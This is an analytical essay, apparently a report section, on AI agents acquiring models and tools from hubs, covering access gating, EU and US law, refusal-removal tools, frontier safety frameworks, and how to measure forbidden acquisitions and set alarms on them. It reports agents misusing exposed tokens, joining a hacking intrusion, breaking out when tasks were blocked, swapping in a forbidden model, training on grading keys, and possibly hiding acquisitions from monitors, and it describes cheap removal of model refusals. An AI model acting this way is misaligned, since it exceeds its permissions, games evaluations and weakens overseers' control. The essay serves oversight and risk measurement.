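Gating also makes the rules clear. It can be hard to say whether an agent did wrong by downloading a model that is open to everyone, but an agent that borrows a token to get past a gate has crossed a limit that somebody set on purpose. Users can reinforce gating by giving an agent its own narrow token, so that it doesn't inherit all of their permissions.

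Gating therefore suits new or specialised models that have few copies and a small group of legitimate users. A biology lab that knows most of the researchers in its field could check requests properly. For a general model with hundreds of copies, automatic approval does little more than record who requested access.

### What European law requires

The EU AI Act places its duties for general-purpose models on the provider, the company that develops a model and puts it on the market. Providers must document the model, inform businesses that build on it, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. A provider that releases a model under a free and open-source licence is exempt from the first two duties.

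The exemption ends if the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. The provider then has to evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) explains that the law presumes systemic risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations), and that the European Commission uses 10²³ as a sign that a model is general-purpose.

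A common estimate of training computation is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Training a 27-billion-parameter model on 14 trillion tokens would take about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Such a model therefore counts as general-purpose but falls well below the threshold for presuming systemic risk, even though it is about the largest ordinary model that fits on a gaming graphics card.

People who alter a model are under still less pressure. Gomes notes that only a significant modification makes someone a provider, and that removing refusals takes very little computing power. Fine-tuning the same model on 10 million tokens would take less than a millionth of the original computation. Gomes calls this a blind spot, which is fair for duties on providers, but other laws may apply to whoever uses the altered model.

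Hosting falls mainly under another law, the Digital Services Act. It shields a host from liability for users' uploads if the host doesn't know they are illegal and acts quickly once it finds out. It also rules out a general duty to monitor uploads. This works reasonably well for an illegal image, which a moderator can look at. Gorwa and Veale argue that AI models are harder to moderate because they can both contain content and serve as open-ended tools. Verifying a complaint that a model could produce something illegal may take an experiment, and the same may be true of thousands of other models.

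Lawmakers can also target the application instead of the model. In late July 2026, the EU was close to banning apps that digitally undress people. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) describes the objection that these tools don't need to be apps, because they are already on Hugging Face. An agent with access to Hugging Face Spaces could call one of these tools directly.

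### The dispute in the United States

The American debate in 2026 has been partly about images and partly about hacking. In a letter to Hugging Face sent on 30 July, Senator Hassan asked how the company reviews Spaces, how many it has removed, and whether the hub, the person who runs the Space, or the model's developer is responsible for preventing misuse. The letter doesn't create any duty, but a law would have to settle who is responsible, and that would be just as difficult for an agent that combines several people's models.

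After the July intrusion, security experts told Axios that open models would be able to carry out similar attacks within months. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, called removing the models' safeguards "trivial".

The industry has lobbied in the other direction. Huang and other technology leaders wrote an open letter arguing that open weights broaden access to AI and keep leadership from concentrating in a few companies. Nvidia stands to gain because people who run their own models need chips, but that doesn't make the argument wrong. Companies that sell access to closed models have an interest in the opposite conclusion.

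### The case against tighter access

Gomes makes the most developed argument that restrictions could backfire. If people can't get open models through well-known sites, they may turn to informal channels, foreign providers or unapproved tools, where nobody can monitor their use. Open models also matter most to countries that can't train their own. Gomes cites research that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered GPUs.

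The evidence for displacement mostly concerns goods other than models. Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, and a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees used prohibited AI tools. Model weights are easier to move than chips, so displacement could well be greater for models. But it would reduce oversight less than Gomes implies, because a hub's operators can see only that someone downloaded a model, not what they did with it.

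Gomes also argues that restricting downloads doesn't address the underlying weakness, since researchers have removed safeguards from closed models too. In one experiment, doing so took ten training examples and less than $0.20 on OpenAI's fine-tuning service. The comparison is weaker than it looks because a provider can inspect the training data, withdraw the altered model and close the account, while nobody has that control over a model downloaded to a private machine.

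Gomes accepts some restrictions. The paper accepts that monitored cloud services with subsidised access would keep more activity where someone can audit it, and proposes building checks into the chips that run models. These checks would apply wherever an agent got the weights. But chips already in use don't have them, and governments would have to agree on who controls them.

A more immediate objection to approval processes is that defenders may need a capable model quickly. When Hugging Face's staff had to analyse the July attack, filters on commercial models blocked them, but GLM-5.2 did not. A two-day approval process would have been too slow to help them. Hugging Face advised other organisations to have a capable open model tested and ready before an emergency.

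That is a good argument against restricting open models in general, but it hardly supports hosting models whose refusals have been removed, because the staff used the official release with its refusals intact. Some legitimate security work may need a model that refuses less, but removing refusals helped little with such work in Isaac and Gervais's tests on small models. Hugging Face also said it wasn't arguing against safety measures on commercial models.

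People who work on removing refusals disagree about what the hub should do. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed the removal tool Heretic, told Stokel-Walker that it merely "turns a model into an answering machine". Andrew Arditi, whose research helped make the technique possible, was torn. The security expert Alan Woodward accepted that determined criminals could alter models themselves, but thought that offering altered models to everyone was different.

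Woodward's distinction matters for agents too. A capable agent could remove a model's refusals on its own, but it would need hardware and time, and would have to set out to do it. It can download a copy with the refusals already removed using one command. Removing the most capable altered models from the main hubs would make them harder to obtain, and defenders would lose little because they can use the official versions.

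## Whether acquisition should be a separate risk indicator

A repository can record what an account downloads, but only the company or person running an agent can see everything it acquires and compare that with its instructions. Developers already measure how well their models can hack, help with biology and do AI research. A separate measure of acquisition would take work to build and monitor, so it is justified only if it reveals something those measures miss.

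### Indicators, thresholds and incident reports

A risk indicator is a quantity that people track because a change in it signals a change in risk. Airports count near misses for this reason. A near miss hurts nobody, and airports don't close after a set number of them, but a rising count is a reason to investigate.

A capability threshold is a level of ability that a developer describes in advance and links to a duty. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, Astra is the company's first model to reach the "Critical" threshold in cybersecurity, which requires stronger safeguards.

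An incident report describes one event after it happens. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, staff investigate an incident's cause, scope and impact, then check whether the law requires them to report it. An outside authority might never learn of a forbidden download that did no damage.

Indicators often have thresholds. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives automated tests "indicative thresholds", which are scores that suggest a model may have reached a capability level. An internal safety group then weighs the other evidence and decides whether it has. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets "alert thresholds" slightly below its critical levels, in case a model reaches a critical level before the next full assessment.

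A model can cross an early warning threshold while the risk is still low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

A useful indicator has to be measurable and has to change before the harm occurs. OpenAI's definition of critical self-improvement includes a leading indicator, which is an AI agent that does research better than any human scientist. It also includes a lagging indicator, which is a generation of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. The acceleration would be well under way by the time anyone could confirm the lagging indicator.

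There is some evidence that unsanctioned acquisition can be a leading indicator of more serious incidents. OpenAI's agents were already misusing exposed tokens in late May, more than six weeks before the intrusion at Hugging Face, so a count of such events would have risen early enough to give warning. But this is a single case picked with hindsight, and the two episodes may be unconnected. A fair test would also count the small violations that led to nothing.

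An indicator must also add information. If *H* is serious harm, *C* is everything a developer already measures and *A* is a measure of acquisition, then *A* is worth having only if

P(*H* | *A*, *C*) ≠ P(*H* | *C*).

Suppose two models have the same scores for hacking, biology and general ability, but one acquires far more models and tools than its instructions allow. If that model is no more dangerous than the other, a separate indicator for acquisition is redundant.

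### Where acquisition falls in current frameworks

Besides the OpenAI and Google frameworks, the main texts are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, and METR's rogue replication threat model (2024). None of them has a separate measure for the acquisition of models and tools.

| Document | Status of acquisition | Where it falls |
|---|---|---|
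| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Named | Part of autonomous replication, which OpenAI studies but does not formally track |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Absent from the thresholds | Anthropic's risk assessments cover it as part of a model's escape |
| Google's Frontier Safety Framework | Implied | Tool use, stealth and AI research |
| EU Code of Practice, as OpenAI applies it | Named as an example | The highest tier of loss of control |
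| METR's rogue replication model | Named | Agents obtain money and computing power in order to spread |

OpenAI's definition of autonomous replication is demanding. A model must be able to survive, copy itself, resist shutdown, acquire resources and commit crimes that together cause severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must also do this without abilities from the three categories OpenAI tracks: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The July agents got most of what they took by hacking, so they would have fallen outside the definition even if they had caused severe harm.

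OpenAI used to track replication as part of a broader category called model autonomy. In 2025 it split that category and moved replication to a research list because the threat model was not mature enough. To be tracked, a capability must create a risk that is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Downloading a model isn't severe enough to meet these criteria. That is a good reason not to make acquisition a tracked category, but it could still be an indicator, just as airports count near misses although nobody dies in them. The framework may soon change, since OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would revise it.

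Anthropic's four thresholds cover known types of chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. Acquisition appears below the level of these thresholds, in one of the six routes to harm in Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview. This route begins with the model copying its own weights or, in the surrogate case, "potentially another model" to an outside server. The model then sets up a scaffold and pays for or steals more computing power.

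Anthropic thought the most likely cause of such an escape would be an extreme workaround for a blocked task. Three months later, OpenAI's agents broke out because their tasks were blocked, though they did not copy a model. Anthropic also judged that escape had less potential for major harm than most other routes. It suggested that catching a model trying to escape might reduce risk more than a successful escape would increase it.

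Anthropic also checks for incentives before training. It looked for training environments in which gathering resources or influence would help a model earn a high reward, and found none that scored highly. This check could give an earlier warning than counting downloads, because it happens before the model trains in the environment. It would miss an incentive that nobody recognised, such as one created by a task that is accidentally impossible.

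Google does not name acquisition or replication as a separate risk indicator. Its security measures guard against a model copying itself to outside systems, which is a different problem from an agent fetching someone else's model. Its testers do add scaffolds and other aids to approximate the systems people will build. Google also expects AI research to speed up through "systems of models integrated with workflows, rather than the model alone", so it accepts that testing a model by itself can be misleading.

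Google has added a lower set of levels to spot less extreme risks sooner, according to Flynn, King and Dragan's *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (2025, updated by Google in April 2026). One of these levels concerns stealth and awareness of surroundings. A measure of acquisition would fit better in this lower set than among the critical levels.

OpenAI's governance framework is the company's public summary of how it complies with the EU Code. It sorts loss of control into three tiers, most of which OpenAI calls exploratory. The top tier includes a model that "can acquire resources and expand capacity against active countermeasures". Much weaker agents already acquire models and tools every day, but the lower tiers do not mention acquisition, which makes it look like a sign of extreme ability.

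In METR's threat model, agents that nobody controls gain money and computing power, copy themselves and avoid shutdown. RepliBench divides replication into similar parts. The AI Security Institute reasons that a model that fails at any one part probably can't replicate, which lets a developer argue that a model is safe because it fails at one. Copying out their own weights was among the hardest parts for models. An agent that can reach a hub can use a surrogate instead, so failing at that part is much less reassuring.

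### The case for a separate measure

Testing a model alone can miss what it could do with other models or tools. Jones and colleagues showed this for pairs of models, and ToolMaker turned researchers' code into medical tools that did work its own model could not have done alone. However, public skills had a small measured effect when agents had to find them themselves.

Developers also test models with scaffolds and tools. OpenAI uses the best scaffolds available, and its critical threshold for cybersecurity refers to a "tool-augmented model". In these tests, though, the evaluator usually chooses the tools.

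A hub also keeps changing after the test. An agent might fail a task in March and pass it in September with the same weights, because somebody uploaded a suitable specialist model in June. OpenAI already treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on capability, since scaffolds keep improving. Repeating a test with a hub available would show whether that bound had changed, which the original scores can't do.

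Surrogates strengthen the case for a separate indicator because many safeguards are tied to one model. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every token it generates. These detectors don't monitor a surrogate unless somebody installs them on it too. OpenAI requires this monitoring for training and evaluation runs in which models at least as capable as Sol use tools, but most models that an agent could download are less capable than Sol.

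Later stages of the same system examine the agent's tool actions, so they should detect it downloading and starting a surrogate, but they would miss the surrogate's reasoning afterwards. This part of the argument also depends on behavior that agents have shown only on request, as in the Palisade study. A count of unrequested surrogates would probably be zero for now. That is acceptable for an early warning, but it makes checking that the warning works difficult.

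Downloads are also easier to count than intentions because they leave records. A package server can log the file, time and account for each download, and a program can compare the log with a list of permitted items using very little computing power. By contrast, OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.

The records are incomplete, however. A hub's log doesn't include files copied from a neighbouring machine, and a log doesn't show what the user asked for. Records also help only if someone acts on them. In June, OpenAI's on-call staff let a run continue after the alert.

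### The case against

The total number of acquisitions can't serve as a risk indicator, because downloads are routine and the total would mostly track how many people use agents. Hugging Face has counted tens of millions of requests from agents, and nearly all of them were presumably ordinary work. This objection doesn't apply to a count of only forbidden acquisitions.

A more serious objection is that skill at acquiring models and tools rises with general ability, which developers already measure. Palisade's results fit this well, since newer Claude models were much better than older ones at installing a surrogate. If the correlation between general ability and acquisition skill across models were 0.9, general ability would account for 0.9², or 81%, of the variation in acquisition skill. Some of the other 19% would be measurement error, so a separate measure would add little.

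The objection fails for propensity, because a score for general ability would not have predicted any of the following results. In the office tasks set by Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, some leading models took no shortcuts while others took many. In PostTrainBench, the much weaker Kimi K2.5 broke rules at least as often as Opus 4.6. OpenAI could suppress most attacks on outside systems by changing only the instructions and scaffold.

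Existing risk categories also cover much of what these agents might do. Stealing credentials is a cybersecurity risk, and installing a protein design model may be a biological one. Retraining a successor falls under AI research, and deceiving monitors falls under Anthropic's misalignment threshold or OpenAI's research category for undermining safeguards.

In the remaining cases, an agent takes something it was told not to take, without hacking anything or helping with a weapon. Two examples are Kimi's swap of one small model for another and the use of a grading key to write training data. Neither did any real harm, but they should be counted because an early warning is most useful while the violations are still small.

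A last objection is that an agent adds little marginal risk (risk beyond what already exists) by downloading a public model, because its user could have downloaded it too. This follows the reasoning in Google's framework, which treats a model as adding less risk if other public models can do the same with weaker safeguards. The objection is convincing for misuse, where a person wants the harmful result and would find another way to it, but not for an agent that acts unasked, because its user may never have wanted the model.

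The evidence doesn't justify a threshold or a tracked category for acquisition. Developers can measure an agent's ability to acquire models and tools by adding a condition to tests they already run. They should measure the rate of forbidden acquisition separately, because it varies for reasons that ability scores don't capture.

### Measuring the gain from a hub

To measure ability, an evaluator would run the same tasks with and without access to a hub, using the same model, scaffold and time limit:

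gain = score with the hub − score without it.

The nearest published figure is Claude Opus 4.6's gain from public skills, from 35.4% to 38.4%. With 252 runs in each condition, and treating the runs as independent, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.384 × 0.616 / 252 + 0.354 × 0.646 / 252) ≈ 0.084,

or 8.4 points. The gain of 3.0 points could easily be chance. Reducing the margin to 3 points would take about 2,000 runs in each condition, which is expensive for tasks that last hours.

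The gain can also shrink as models improve. A model that scores 95% alone can gain at most 5 points, however good it is at finding help. Dividing the gain by the room left for improvement deals with this:

share of the remaining gap closed = gain / (100 − score without the hub).

A rise from 35.4% to 38.4% closes 4.6% of the gap, while a rise from 90% to 95% closes half of it.

A large gain in score might come from cheating. Hubs hold the questions and answers of many benchmarks, and some agents in PostTrainBench trained on them. Bengio and colleagues report that models now exploit loopholes in evaluations more often, so an evaluator would need to write new tasks and check what each agent downloaded. A large gain can also be real but harmless, as when an agent learns to transcribe speech, so the tasks need to test abilities that could lead to the harms a developer worries about.

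A small gain can also be falsely reassuring if the agent is just bad at searching. Evaluators can check for this by adding a condition in which people choose the resources. Hand-picked skills raised Claude's pass rate by 20.0 points when it was told to load them all. The difference between 20 points and 3 is a rough estimate of how much Claude could gain if it chose skills as well as a person does. That improvement could happen quickly, without anyone uploading anything new.

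Testing dangerous abilities with a live hub also conflicts with containment, because it gives a capable model a route to the internet. Since July, OpenAI has put more controls between its riskier research workloads and the internet. A frozen copy of part of a hub would be safer, but the evaluator would again be choosing the tools, this time by selecting from three million models. The copy would also start to go out of date immediately.

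### Counting unsanctioned acquisitions

To measure propensity, a developer could count

rate = 1,000 × (runs with at least one unsanctioned acquisition / all runs).

It makes sense to count runs instead of files, because one agent that downloads 500 files would otherwise dominate the total. The developer also needs many runs to estimate the rate precisely. Kimi K2.5 swapped in a forbidden model in one of its 28 PostTrainBench runs, a rate of 36 per thousand with a 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 180. If *n* independent runs contain no violations, the true rate could still be as high as roughly 3,000/*n* per thousand, so a thousand clean runs are compatible with a rate of 3 per thousand.

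The violation rate depends on the rules as much as on the agent. A company that bans all new software will record more violations than one that bans nothing, even if their agents behave identically. The rate also depends on the tasks, because agents break rules far more often when they can't finish a task by permitted means. A developer could halve its rate just by setting fewer impossible tasks, which would improve safety but would not mean that the model had become more trustworthy.

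Better detection can make the rate rise. If monitors catch a share *d* of violations, then, leaving false alarms aside,

recorded rate = *d* × true rate.

If a company improved its monitors from catching 45% of acquisitions to catching 90%, its reported rate would double without any change in its agents' behaviour, and if it stopped monitoring, the reported rate would fall to zero. Training models to avoid whatever the monitors flag would be even worse, since the models might learn to hide acquisitions instead of avoiding them.

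A simple rate also treats every violation as equal and independent. An agent that installs an unapproved spreadsheet library counts the same as one that takes a cloud provider's credentials. In July, hundreds of agents joined the same attack, which would have made the rate jump even though the attack was closer to a single event. Grading violations by severity and reporting linked runs together would help with both problems.

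Models may also behave better when they detect a test, so developers could keep two versions of the count. One would use a fixed set of tasks and rules, to compare models fairly. The other would come from logs of ordinary use, which gives fewer signs of a test, but nobody knows how many violations go undetected there.

### An invented example of false alarms

A developer could also use acquisitions to trigger an alarm while agents are still running, but this is difficult because forbidden acquisitions are rare and permitted ones are common.

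Suppose a company runs 100,000 agents. Of these, 5,000 acquire something, and 10 of the 5,000 do so without permission. An alarm that sounds for every acquisition catches all 10, but it is right only

10 / 5,000 = 0.2%

of the time. Now suppose the company adds a check that compares each acquisition with the agent's instructions and permissions. The check catches 90% of the forbidden acquisitions and wrongly flags 1% of the permitted ones. That gives 9 true alarms and 0.01 × 4,990, or about 50, false ones, so an alarm is right

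9 / (9 + 50) ≈ 15%

of the time. The table adds a version that applies the same check to every run, whether or not the agent acquired anything. It also shows the staff time if each alarm takes half an hour.

| What sets off the alarm | True alarms | False alarms | Share that are right | Staff time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any acquisition | 10 | 4,990 | 0.2% | 2,500 hours |
| A failed check on an acquisition | 9 | About 50 | 15% | About 30 hours |
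| A failed check on any run | 9 | About 1,000 | 0.9% | About 500 hours |

Acquisition is a poor risk indicator on its own, but it is useful for selecting which runs to check. Applying the check only to runs that acquire something removes 95% of its false alarms.

Whether 15% is good enough depends on what happens after an alarm. Under OpenAI's new system, a highest-priority alert pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't confirm within 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Fifty-nine such alerts in a month would be about two a day, which a large company could handle. If the 100,000 runs all took place in one day, the teams would get an alert about every 24 minutes and would probably start to dismiss them.

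Alarms also become less reliable as agents behave better. If only one of the 5,000 acquisitions were forbidden, less than 2% of the same check's alarms would be correct. For half of its alarms to be correct in the original example, the check could wrongly flag only about 0.18% of permitted acquisitions, less than a fifth of the original rate.

The check also misses one of the ten forbidden acquisitions. The July attack depended heavily on one agent's discoveries, so a single missed acquisition could be enough to enable an attack.
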